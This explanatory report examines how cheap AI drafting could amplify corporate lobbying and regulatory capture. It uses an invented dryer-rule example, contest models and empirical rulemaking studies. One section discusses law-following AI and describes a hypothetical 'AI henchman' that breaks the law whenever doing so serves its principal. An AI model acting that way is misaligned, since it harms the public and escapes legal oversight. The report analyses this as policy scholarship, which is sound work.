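# AI-amplified lobbying, regulatory capture and legislative drafting by firms

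## How firms take part in making law, and what law-following AI is

Business firms help to write the rules that bind them. They lobby legislators, send regulators data and proposed wording, sue over rules they dislike, and settle through daily practice what vague requirements mean. In the United States all of this is legal within broad limits, and most of it is office work, such as reading bills, drafting letters and assembling evidence. Language models can now do much of that work. Some legal scholars also want AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to use the law as their standard of conduct and refuse orders that break it. These two developments are in tension because a standard of conduct restrains a powerful institution only as long as the institution cannot easily rewrite it.

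### One rule, from idea to enforcement

Suppose Congress wants household tumble dryers to use less electricity. The rule in this example and Tarn, a dryer maker, are invented, but the procedure is the ordinary US federal one.

The process starts when a senator's staff drafts a bill directing the Department of Energy to limit the electricity a dryer may use per load. A committee holds hearings and amends the bill, both chambers pass it, and the president signs it. Tarn can meet the staff, testify, or pay a trade association to do both. It can also offer legislators ready-made statutory text, known as a model bill, a practice more common in state legislatures than in Congress. Tarn can benefit from the dryer bill without opposing it. For example, its lobbyist might ask for a condition that any limit be "economically justified". If adopted, this harmless-sounding condition would make every dispute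 about a limit's cost also a dispute about whether the limit is lawful. Federal law requires professional lobbyists above certain thresholds to register and report their clients and income, but it does not restrict how much they may lobby.

The statute doesn't specify the number, so the Department sets it through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, considers public comments and issues a final rule. Before the Department publishes its proposal, its engineers need to know how much a heat pump adds to the price of a dryer, and the people who know work for Tarn and its competitors. So Tarn sends cost data, offers factory visits and asks for meetings, including with the White House office that reviews major rules. The Department then proposes a limit of 2.0 kilowatt-hours per load, below the 2.6 that Tarn's cheapest model uses.

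Anyone may file a comment for sixty days in the docket, the public file that holds the proposal, the comments and eventually the final rule. Tarn files ninety pages with an engineering annex arguing for 2.4, and a consumer group files six pages arguing for 1.8. Tarn may also ask its dealers and customers to write in. An organized effort that produces many similar comments is called a mass comment campaign, and it is lawful when the commenters are real and willing. Astroturfing is paid advocacy presented as spontaneous public opinion, and a company that invents commenters risks committing fraud. The Department does not count comments as votes, but it must answer the significant points in them, because a court may strike down a rule whose explanation ignores those points. This gives an advantage to parties that can produce long technical submissions. Scholars use the term information capture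 when a party gains control over the decision through the sheer volume and complexity of its submissions.

The Department settles on 2.2 kilowatt-hours, explains why, and gives manufacturers three years to comply. Tarn can now ask Congress to overturn the rule or petition the Department to amend it.

The limit applies to a "normal load", but dryers have a dozen settings and it is unclear which one counts. Tarn writes to the Department for guidance, sends an engineer to the committee that drafts the test method, and in the meantime tests its machines on a gentle setting that few customers use. If its competitors do the same, and the Department's guidance later accepts the common practice, the manufacturers' way of complying has become part of what the rule means. The sociologist Lauren Edelman named this process legal endogeneity, meaning that organizations' own compliance practices come to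 define what the law requires of them.

Tarn can also sue. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies act, courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. Tarn's lawyers argue that 2.2 is not economically justified, relying on the words that Tarn's lobbyist put into the statute years before. A company subject to dozens of such rules is a repeat player, a party that is often in similar legal contests. It can settle a weak case and wait for a better one. A household that sues over its electricity bill is a one-shotter and has only that one case.

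Consumer groups, rival manufacturers and state governments may use the same opportunities to take part. Officials also need much of what firms tell them. If the Department set the limit without consulting anyone who builds dryers, it could easily choose one that manufacturers can't meet.

### When influence becomes capture

Industry influence is not a defect in itself. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues call industry participation an important part of the policy process. They reserve "regulatory capture" for cases where industry co-opts regulation so that private welfare comes before public welfare.

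Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a more demanding test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection they edited. They define capture as a regulated industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly moving regulation, as written or as applied, away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest. Someone who alleges capture must say what the public interest in the matter is, in terms that others can dispute. They must also show that policy moved away from it, and that the industry wanted the move and did something capable of causing it.

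The test for capture excludes some rules that benefit manufacturers, as two variations on the dryer example show. Suppose Tarn's newest machines already use 1.9 kilowatt-hours, and Tarn campaigns for the 2.2 limit because it will push a rival out of the cheap end of the market. Tarn profits, but this is not capture, because households save more on electricity than they pay extra for the dryer. It is also not capture if the Department misreads its own test data and sets a limit of 2.8. The public loses and the manufacturers benefit, but they did nothing to cause the mistake.

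Suppose that in every submission the manufacturers present only the highest estimates of what heat pumps cost, and the Department adopts 2.8 based on them when fuller figures would have supported 2.2. This case involves intent, action and public loss, though nobody has broken the law. But a single rule is weak evidence of capture, which Carpenter and Moss define as consistent or repeated.

The test's weak point is its benchmark, because people disagree about how to weigh the price of a dryer against the cost of running it. Anyone who wanted 1.8 will be tempted to call 2.2 captured. Carpenter and Moss reduce this problem by distinguishing degrees of capture. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, while in weak capture, the industry has made a rule less effective but the rule still does some good.

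A limit of 2.8 that came about in this way would still be valid. Tarn would have to obey it, and courts would enforce it. In the rest of this report, "captured law" means valid law that a regulated party has shaped mainly for its own benefit.

### What a law-following agent refuses

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the proposal. It considers agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal, the person or organization whose instructions it carries out, but refuses to break the law. A later report, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), makes explicit that the agent refuses both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. For example, the agent would refuse if Tarn told it to put a false energy label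 on a dryer, and it would not use a false label on its own initiative if Tarn told it only to raise sales.

The opposite of a law-following AI is an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this contrast to an older one in legal philosophy, between Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about law only for its penalties, and the people H. L. A. Hart described, who take rules as standards for judging their own conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build agents to behave like the people Hart described, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside the agents.

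One legal obstacle to law-following AI is that the law currently imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person, so strictly speaking it has no law to break. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily any rights. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) also discusses designing agents to follow the rules that would apply if they were human, which would require no change in the law.

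Refusal limits the powerful because they need other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers, clerks and prison guards can refuse illegal orders, partly from conscience and partly because they can go to jail. An AI agent doesn't fear jail, so a government that replaces its staff with AI agents that obey any order loses a check that it may never have written down. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but may have nobody to sue if the warden is an AI, because the AI is not a "person" under the civil rights statute, the state has immunity, and the medical staff believed the note. Since punishment afterwards fails in such a case, O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to be designed to refuse illegal orders. They see similar principles in company law, where directors who deliberately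 cause a corporation to break the law breach their duty of good faith, and in agency law, where an agent has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction.

They also defend choosing law over a developer's own ethical code. They argue that in a republic, law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values because elected bodies pass it and independent courts interpret it. People also broadly agree on where to find the law and who settles disputes about it. Law captured by firms is a bigger problem for this argument than for the rest of their case.

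Law-following AI is a more tentative proposal for firms than its name suggests. It does not require agents to obey every law. It gives priority to central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, the law of civil wrongs, over "more niche areas", which might well include a limit on dryer electricity. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) hold strong views on agents that exercise the government's coercive powers, but not on how to regulate agents that work for private principals. Kolt and colleagues give more attention to commercial uses, such as an agent that markets a product without fraudulent claims and one that builds a website without infringing copyright. They describe compliance with law as a lower bound on good conduct.

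Under any of these versions, the agent would not refuse to lobby for a change in the law, because asking for a different law does not violate the current one. Tarn's agent would refuse to bribe a committee member or falsify test results in a comment, but it would draft the model bill, the ninety-page comment and the legal brief, because a human employee could lawfully write all of them. This is reasonable because an agent that refused to help people seek legal change would help preserve the current law in favor of whoever last shaped it, and would take an ordinary political freedom away from its principal. Oddly, though, an agent that will not sell a 2.6 kilowatt-hour dryer while the limit is 2.2 can work to raise the limit to 2.8, and will sell the dryer once the higher limit takes effect.

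### The argument in four premises

John Nay gave an early warning about AI lobbying in *Large Language Models as Lobbyists* (2023), which also reported a small trial of language models on lobbying tasks. Nay regards legislation as the best available record of what citizens value, better than polls, which cover only mainstream issues and whose results shift with the wording of the question. AI systems could learn from that record what they ought not to do. But if AI comes to shape the law significantly, Nay argued, it corrupts the only democratically legitimate source of such guidance. This could happen gradually, even without an AI that seeks power, as people check less and less of what their software sends to agencies and congressional staff.

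*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) has since developed the point, calling it "dizzyingly circular" to steer AI agents by rules that AI agents help to make. It gives examples of governments that already draft with AI or plan to, including a Brazilian city that used it for legislation in 2023. Kolt and colleagues compare this circularity to regulatory capture and legal endogeneity. In both works, the AI system ends up writing its own rules. The worry about firms requires only a company that knows what it wants and has a supply of cheap labor to pursue it.

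1. AI makes influence work cheap.
2. Cheaper influence work yields more influence.
3. The gain goes mainly to those who are already powerful.
4. Law then changes faster than the duty to obey it constrains them.

If all four premises hold, a requirement that AI agents obey the law will restrain powerful institutions much less than its supporters hope. But the first could be true while the rest are false. If Tarn, its rivals and the consumer group all file nine hundred pages where they used to file ninety or six, the Department may pay less attention to each page, and nobody will have gained influence.

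Nay doubted the third premise from the start, thinking that cheaper lobbying might help non-profits and individual citizens more than well-funded organizations. Nay added that campaign donations arguably matter more than anything a language model can write. The consumer group can now afford its own engineering annex, but it still lacks Tarn's cost data.

The fourth premise is about speed. Suppose the 2.2 limit costs Tarn $10 million a year once it takes effect. If Tarn needs eight years from that date to get the limit relaxed, obeying it costs $80 million. If Tarn needs only two years, the cost falls by three quarters to $20 million, even if its agents obey perfectly throughout. If Tarn wins the change during the three years before the limit takes effect, it never has to obey the limit. But much of the time that lawmaking takes has nothing to do with drafting. Writing faster does not shorten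 the sixty days for comments, the committee calendar or the wait for a court date.

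## What models of lobbying predict when influence gets cheaper

Cheaper drafting gives a firm more influence only if a shortage of drafting had limited its influence. Scholars who have modeled lobbying since the 1960s disagree about which resource is scarce. It might be the ability to organize, working hours in a legislator's office, or officials' capacity to read. A language model can supply some of these much more easily than others.

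### Who organizes, and what they ask for

Suppose a looser limit on dryer electricity is worth $90 million to five manufacturers and costs twelve million households $10 each, or $120 million in all. The households have more at stake together, but a $10 loss is not worth an evening's work to any one of them, and a household that does nothing benefits just as much if others succeed. Each manufacturer has $18 million at stake on average and only four others to persuade. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with concentrated interests organize more easily than large groups with diffuse ones. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson applies this argument to technology and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

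In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler treated regulation as a good that industries demand and political parties supply. An industry can ask the state for cash, barriers against new competitors, measures that hurt substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler thought most industries would prefer barriers to cash, because newcomers would take a share of any cash. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In return, industries give the parties votes and resources such as campaign contributions. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, although the phrase never appears in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

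Stigler's evidence was uneven. In the early 1930s, states set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where railroads ran longer hauls, on which trucks competed less. That fits the theory well. But in his analysis of when states began to license eleven occupations, more than half of the estimates were not statistically significant.

Sam Peltzman made the theory less one-sided in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, a politician needs support from both producers and consumers. Raising a regulated price wins support from producers and loses it from consumers, so the politician raises it until the next increase would lose as much support as it gained. The price usually falls between the competitive level and the monopoly level. AI would lower the price if it made consumers quicker to notice a high price and punish politicians for it,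 and raise the price if it helped producers reward politicians. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman has also pointed out that useful safety rules can favor big companies, because large firms bear the cost of drug trials or bank reporting more easily than small ones.

Stigler expected weakly felt preferences to count for more if citizens could learn about policies and express their views more cheaply. AI might lower both costs. Suppose an agent charges a household 50 cents to read the Department of Energy's proposal and file a comment. That is far less than the $10 the household has at stake, but if its comment has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome, the comment is worth only a thousandth of a cent. Cheap drafting therefore doesn't solve Olson's problem by itself. It helps a consumer group that already has members and a budget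 much more than it helps households that have no group.

### Free labor for legislators who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who are already allies. If lobbying were mainly about changing minds, they would focus on the undecided. Campaign money doesn't explain this pattern well either. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) cites an analysis in which farm groups appeared to buy votes on the 1985 farm bill for about $180 each in extra contributions, which seems too little to be a real price.

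In one model of lobbying, legislators care about many issues but have too little staff time for them. A lobbyist specializes in one issue and offers policy analysis, draft text and information about which legislators are wavering. This help lets the legislator do more of what they already wanted to do, so it doesn't depend on a bargain that someone would have to enforce.

An example shows why allies are the best targets. A senator's office has 100 staff hours a week and spends ten of them on appliance rules. Tarn's lobbyist saves the staff five hours by writing a speech they were going to write anyway. If the senator's priorities stay the same, the office spends half an hour of the saved time on appliance rules and four and a half hours on everything else. An office that already spends 60 of its 100 hours on appliance rules would add three.

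Hall and Deardorff think that most lobbying is closer to a matching grant, in which the help grows with the office's own effort. An idea for an amendment is useless until staff develop it and the senator wins over colleagues. If the lobbyist adds an hour of work for every hour staff spend on appliance rules, each staff hour on those rules achieves twice as much, and the staff have a reason to take hours away from other issues.

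On this account, cheaper lobbying labor should lead legislators who already agree with the lobbyist to produce more bills, amendments and speeches, but should change few votes. The legislator's own time limits the growth, because Tarn's language models cannot take the senator's place in a negotiation. Once the senator's staff use language models too, a speech drafted by Tarn saves them little work, but Tarn's cost data and its knowledge of which colleagues are wavering remain valuable.

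Hall and Deardorff's model predicts that legislators will welcome a public interest group that has expertise but no campaign money. Such groups could offer more if analysis cost less. Still, Hall and Deardorff conclude that groups able to pay for research and professional lobbyists have an advantage, which can distort representation even if no legislator acts corruptly.

### Winning by volume

Unlike legislators, agencies can't choose whom to listen to, and US law sets almost no limit on the length or quality of what people file. Most writers have a reason to be brief because a bored reader will stop reading, but an agency has to keep going. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this lack of pressure to be concise "filter failure" and explains how it leads to information capture.

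Letters, meetings, comments and petitions for reconsideration accumulate over the life of a rule. Groups with less money can't keep up with the reading, so they drop out. Nobody is then left to challenge the weak parts of the remaining parties' filings, and the rule comes to favor those parties. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when nobody set out to overwhelm them.

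AI reduces the work of reading as well as writing. A consumer group that could never get through Tarn's ninety pages can have a summary in a minute, but finding the one wrong assumption about compressor prices in the engineering annex may still take an engineer. Information capture should get worse if AI reduces the work of producing pages more than the work of checking them, and otherwise it could ease.

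A recent test in AI regulation gives the theory little support. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments from 40 US federal dockets about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while those from governments, universities and civil society groups contained more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little sign that comments alone are a means of information capture. But comparing comments of equal length removes the effect of volume, which is a large part of Wagner's mechanism. The study also excluded reports attached as supplements and did not cover phone calls and meetings, which are part of Wagner's mechanism too.

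### A contest with numbers

Unlike these theories, the Tullock contest, a model named after Gordon Tullock, quantifies what happens when costs fall for both sides at once. It treats lobbying as a lottery in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the tickets.

Side 1, the manufacturers, values winning at V1 and produces x1 units of effort, here text, at a cost of c1 per unit. Side 2, a consumer group, has V2, x2 and c2. V2 is the stake that the group can actually mobilize, which because of Olson's problem is much smaller than the households' total loss. Side 1 wins with probability

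p1 = x1 / (x1 + x2)

and chooses x1 to make V1·p1 − c1·x1 as large as possible. One more unit of text raises its chance by x2/(x1 + x2)², so it keeps writing until the gain from another unit equals the cost. Side 2 does the same:

V1·x2 / (x1 + x2)² = c1  
V2·x1 / (x1 + x2)² = c2

Dividing the first equation by the second gives x1/x2 = (V1/c1)/(V2/c2), and therefore

p1 = (V1/c1) / (V1/c1 + V2/c2).

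Multiplying the first equation by x1 gives side 1's spending, c1·x1 = V1·p1·p2, where p2 = 1 − p1. Side 1's expected gain net of spending is therefore V1·p1 − V1·p1·p2 = V1·p1², and side 2's is V2·p2². *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) derives the equilibrium efforts for any number of sides.

Let V1 be 90 and V2 be 10, in millions of dollars.

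| Unit cost: manufacturers / group | Manufacturers' chance | Manufacturers spend | Group spends | Total text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 0.90 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.90 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 18 |
| 0.5 / 1 | 0.95 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.64 | 20.7 | 2.3 | 64 |

When both sides' costs halve, each side buys twice as much text for the same money. The docket doubles in length, but nothing else changes, including each side's share.

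When only the manufacturers' cost halves, their chance of winning rises to about 0.95 and their spending falls by almost half. The consumer group, facing worse odds, cuts its effort from 0.9 to 0.5. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found that the weaker side also cuts its effort when the favorite's stake rises. A side's effort depends on its stake divided by its unit cost, so halving the cost has the same effect on effort as doubling the stake.

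In the last row the group's cost falls to a tenth, and the manufacturers' chance of winning drops to about 0.64. The group could save much more than Tarn, which already employs engineers and lawyers and spends part of its budget on factory visits that AI doesn't make cheaper. A small group may have been paying consultants for nearly everything. The closer contest also raises total spending from 9 to 23.

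In *The theory of contests*, Corchón interprets p1 either as a probability or as a policy's position between what two opposing sides want. If the manufacturers want a limit of 2.4 kilowatt-hours and the group wants 1.8, a p1 of 0.90 puts the limit at 2.34, and a p1 of 0.64 puts it at about 2.19.

### Who takes part at all

Lobbying has a fixed cost because somebody has to notice the proposal, learn the procedure and understand the test method, however much anyone writes. If each side decides whether to take part before it spends anything else, the group joins only if its surplus, V2·p2², exceeds this fixed cost. At equal unit costs, that surplus is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1.

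With a fixed cost of 0.2, then, the group stays away and the manufacturers win with almost no effort. If AI cuts the fixed cost to 0.05, the group joins. The manufacturers' chance of winning falls from near certainty to 0.90, and they have to spend 8.1 to keep it there. Equal cuts in both sides' drafting costs had no comparable effect. But if the manufacturers' drafting cost then halves and the group's does not, the group's surplus falls to about 0.03, below the fixed cost, and it leaves again.

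With three or more sides, a weak one may stay out even if there is no fixed cost to taking part. Suppose a landlords' association has its own goal, worth 8. If each unit of text costs everybody 1, the association writes nothing, because its first unit would cost more than it brought in. Halving everybody's costs doesn't change that. If only the association's cost halves, it joins, but the consumer group, the only party representing households, then gives up. The manufacturers win with a probability of about 0.85, slightly lower than before.

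### How far to trust the contest

The result that equal savings change nothing depends on the lottery formula, in which only the ratio of efforts matters. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a formula that uses the difference instead: p1 = 1/(1 + exp(k(x2 − x1))), where p1 is the first side's probability of winning, x1 and x2 are the two sides' efforts, and k sets how much a given lead matters. In his example, k is 0.04, each unit of effort costs 1, and winning is worth 400 to the stronger side and 100 to the weaker. The stronger side spends about 66, the weaker side spends nothing, and the stronger side wins with probability 0.933.

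Halving both costs in this example gives the weaker side a reason to compete again. If it stayed silent, the stronger side would produce 85 units and the weaker side would expect to keep 3. If it instead answered those 85 units with 129 of its own, it would win with a probability of about 0.85 and expect to keep about 21. Hirshleifer's formula, unlike the lottery, also gives a party that files nothing some chance of winning, which suits an agency that has to consider households whether or not they write.

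Both formulas leave out much of what lobbyists rely on, including trust and access. Legislators take calls from people whose earlier information was sound, and Hall and Deardorff note that a lobbyist caught lying can be ruined. They also suggest that campaign contributions may help buy access to allied legislators. AI doesn't make contributions cheaper, and a firm that sends out unchecked AI-written claims could lose trust that took years to build.

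Officials' attention is limited too. If the Department's staff can read only a hundred pages closely, doubling the docket halves the share they read. They might sample the rest, summarize it with a model, or rely on organizations they already know. Relying on known organizations would hurt the new groups that lower fixed costs had brought in.

The contest model's most serious omission is that some of the text firms submit is true and useful. In the model, all effort goes into fighting over a fixed prize, so it is a waste for society. But if Tarn shows that a heat pump adds $200 to the price of a dryer, not the $60 the Department had assumed, the correction may lead to a better rule for households as well, in which case more influence for Tarn would not mean more capture.

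### What would tell the predictions apart

Almost every model here predicts more text, but the models differ on who writes it and what happens to the law. Longer dockets and more bills would therefore do little to show which model is right.

| Observation after AI tools spread | What it would favor |
|---|---|
| Organized industries keep winning even where citizens can comment for almost nothing | Olson and Stigler: organization is scarce, not drafting |
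| Regulated prices move toward consumers once more of them notice the cost | Peltzman's balancing politician |
| Existing allies sponsor more bills and amendments, but few legislators change their votes | Legislative subsidy |
| Poorer groups leave long rulemakings midway, and final rules move toward those who stay | Information capture |
| Both sides file more, while spending and outcomes stay the same | The lottery contest with equal savings |
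| Outcomes move toward whichever side's costs fell further | The lottery contest with unequal savings |
| Groups that never took part before file substantive comments, and some rules change in response | Lower fixed costs |

Unchanged outcomes are the hardest to interpret, because they could mean either that the two sides' savings cancel out or that officials ignore the extra text. A docket in which only one side had adopted AI could separate these explanations. That side should do better than before if the savings had been canceling out, and no better if officials ignore the extra text.

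## Statistical studies of who gets their way in lobbying and rulemaking

Cheaper lobbying can change the law only if lobbying already affects it. Political scientists and economists have tested whether it does by comparing what lobbyists asked for with what happened next. Almost all of their data come from the US federal government, and most predate the wide use of language models, so the findings mostly reflect lobbying when it was more expensive.

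### Bills in Congress

Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues carried out the best-known study of legislation, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They drew lobbyists at random from federal disclosure reports and asked each one which issue they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, which they followed for four years. Policy did not change on about 60 percent of them. Having more money than the other side was only weakly related to winning, partly because rich and poor organizations often lobby on the same side. Existing policy also reflects earlier fights, so a wealthy group that won years ago may now spend heavily just to keep what it has, and its spending will appear to achieve nothing.

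A bill's supporters have to win in committee and on the floor of both chambers, while its opponents can stop it at any one of these stages. If AI makes lobbying cheaper for everyone, it also makes blocking bills cheaper, so more lobbying could leave the law unchanged.

Studies of financial returns seem to contradict the finding that money is only weakly linked to success. In *Measuring Rates of Return on Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz examined a tax holiday that Congress passed in 2004. The holiday temporarily let US companies bring home foreign profits at an effective tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. Companies that had lobbied for it saved about $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying.

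That ratio divides the whole tax saving by the amount spent on lobbying, so it doesn't show what an extra dollar of lobbying would have earned. It assumes that Congress would have done nothing without these companies. Companies that hadn't lobbied could also use the holiday. The study looks only at a campaign that succeeded, and a fair estimate would include the money that companies spent on tax breaks that never passed.

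Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) covers all federal energy legislation in the Congress of 2007–2008, including proposals that failed. Kang modeled how companies and other groups chose how much to spend for and against each policy, and estimated how much the spending changed the policy's chance of enactment. The effect was statistically significant but very small, yet the estimated average return on lobbying spending was over 130 percent.

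A small effect can pay this well because the stakes are so large. Suppose a tax credit for efficient dryers would be worth $230 million to Tarn, and $100,000 of lobbying raises its chance of passing from 5.0 to 5.1 percent. The expected gain is a thousandth of $230 million, or $230,000, which is a return of 130 percent after costs. But the lobbying changes the outcome in only one case in 1,000, so a comparison of winners and losers across 98 issues could easily miss the effect.

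The same arithmetic suggests that cheaper labor might first lead Tarn to lobby on smaller provisions that it used to ignore. At a cost of $100,000, raising a provision's chances by a tenth of a percentage point is worthwhile only if the provision is worth more than $100 million. If the cost falls to $50,000, the threshold falls to $50 million. Nobody else is watching some of these smaller provisions, so Tarn would face no opponent whose savings could cancel out its own.

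### Whose requests agencies follow

Rulemaking leaves better records than legislation because the agency publishes its proposal, the comments and the final text, so researchers can check whether the text moved toward what a commenter wanted. Early studies found little sign that taking part gave industry disproportionate influence, according to a literature review by Tran and colleagues. But in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments with the changes in more than 30 rules and found that agencies altered final rules to suit business commenters but not others.

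*Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Chuck Downing, Gabriel Pündrich and Gabriel Voelcker, summarizes their recent study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They had a language model read more than 65,000 letters about 417 rules proposed between 1995 and 2024, and matched each answer to the specific question the SEC had asked. This produced about 395,000 positions that they could compare with the text of the rules.

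Firms agreed with the SEC's drafts 64 percent of the time, and retail investors (individuals who invest their own money) agreed 39 percent of the time. Firms were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average letter writer to agree with a draft, but their lead shrank to 1.2 points for provisions the SEC later adopted. When the SEC dropped a provision, firms were 8.8 points less likely than average to have wanted it dropped, and retail investors were about 7 points more likely. Downing and colleagues suggest that the SEC finds it easier to abandon a heavily criticized provision than to rewrite it. Retail investors therefore seem to have more influence over which provisions are dropped than over the content of those adopted.

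Firms that met SEC officials were 7.2 percentage points more likely to agree with the proposal. Meetings accompanied 15 percent of firms' responses and about 1 percent of retail investors' responses. Firms that commented through an association were about 5 points more likely to agree with proposals and 2.5 points more likely to agree with adopted rules. A language model can help an individual write a better letter, but it can't provide a meeting with officials or a trade association to comment through.

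Devin Judge-Lord found a similar pattern outside finance in *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, for which he hand-coded a random sample of 182 rulemakings. Community groups from the places most exposed to pollution and tribal governments were among the organizations least likely to get the policy changes they asked for. Changes were more likely when public interest law organizations raised environmental justice concerns. This could be because lawyers know how to turn a grievance into a request that an agency can grant, in which case cheap legal drafting might help the community groups. But the law organizations may also choose winnable cases, or agencies may fear being sued by them.

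### Do large numbers help?

Mass comment campaigns are the form of participation that AI could most obviously multiply. According to Brookings' *More than spam?*, 57 of the 359 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed between 2007 and 2014 drew at least one campaign. Advocacy groups ran three and a half times as many campaigns as industry did, and theirs were on average more than twice as large. But 45 percent of industry campaigns mentioned a specific part of the policy, compared with 25 percent of advocacy campaigns.

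Steven Balla and colleagues studied whether mass comment campaigns change rules, using about 1,000 campaigns aimed at 21 EPA rules proposed between 2012 and 2016. *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, by study co-author Prasad, describes how they compared the campaigns with comments that companies and organizations filed in their own names. The EPA acknowledged 81 percent of the campaigns and 79 percent of the organizations' comments, but it referred to an organization's comment 14 times on average and to a campaign only three times.

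The team then compared requested and actual changes on five points, such as which substances a rule covers and when it takes effect. The changes matched organizations' requests 42 percent of the time and campaigns' requests 26 percent of the time. Prasad concludes that the EPA reads campaigns but may not change a rule because of their numbers alone.

The gap may be partly due to what each side asks for. An organization that wants a deadline moved by six months is asking for less than a campaign that wants a much stricter rule. More than half of the campaigns in the Brookings data supported the EPA's proposal and urged the agency to finalize it. These campaigns succeed when the proposal stays the same, so measuring influence by changes to the proposal misses their successes. Campaigns can also help officials defend a rule against Congress. At a hearing on a 2011 clean air rule, an EPA official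 cited 800,000 supportive comments, about two thirds of which came from campaigns.

### Being cited is not being followed

Agencies explain their final rules in a preamble that discusses the comments and often cites them. Researchers have treated these citations as a sign of influence. Kinnard (2026), for example, counted how often the SEC cited comments from members of Congress between 2010 and 2022. The SEC responded more to higher-quality comments and did not favor committee chairs or the majority party. Kinnard infers that Congress would get more response if it could write longer and more detailed comments, which AI could help with.

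In *Hearing, Not Heeding*, Alexander Love (2026) examined whether federal agencies change their rules in response to the comments they cite. For 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, Love tracked changes in the binding text separately from the preamble. About two thirds of the citations to comments came with no responsive change in the binding text. Agencies regularly cited comments that they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. According to Love, agencies do this to show a court that they considered the objections while keeping the policy they wanted. Similarly, the SEC study found that the agency cited academics, auditors and lawyers far more often than their influence on the final text would predict.

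Commenters also write with the courts in mind. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes a large gap between individuals, whose mass comments tend to add little new information, and organized interests, whose very long comments seem aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. Tarn may therefore gain from its ninety pages even if the Department of Energy changes nothing, because its lawyers can later argue that the Department failed to answer a point on page 63. This would not register as a success in any of the studies that compare proposed and final text.

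When agencies change a rule, the change is often modest. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. Comments on a rule's legal basis got the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy.

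### Following words from comment to rule

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to trace comments into law. Its dataset covers 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. The researchers collected the comments from 16 government sources and used language models to split each proposed or final rule into provisions and each comment into claims. A provision is a single duty, permission, ban, condition or exception. They grouped near-identical comments into one cluster, so a campaign with 50,000 signatures counts once.

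The matching then has three steps. Software first turns each provision and claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the claims closest to each provision. A small trained model discards the unlikely pairs. A larger language model checks the rest, with instructions to treat a comment that opposes a provision as being about it. Spangher and colleagues tested the method on a 2017 Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on internet regulation, in which the agency had cited comments by their identification numbers. The method recovered 88 percent of the known links between comments and responses.

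To measure uptake, the researchers sampled 1,000 pairs, each matching a comment with a provision in the final rule. The agency had modified the provision since the proposal in 800 pairs and added it in 200. A language model then judged whether the final text used specific wording from the comment that was missing from the proposal. It found such direct uptake in 10.8 percent of the pairs with modified provisions and 26 percent of those with added ones. In a further 11.8 and 32 percent, respectively, the agency took up the comment's substance in its own words. A person who checked the labels blind confirmed 80 percent of the direct uptakes but also found borrowed wording in most of the cases the model had labeled otherwise, so the rates are probably not inflated.

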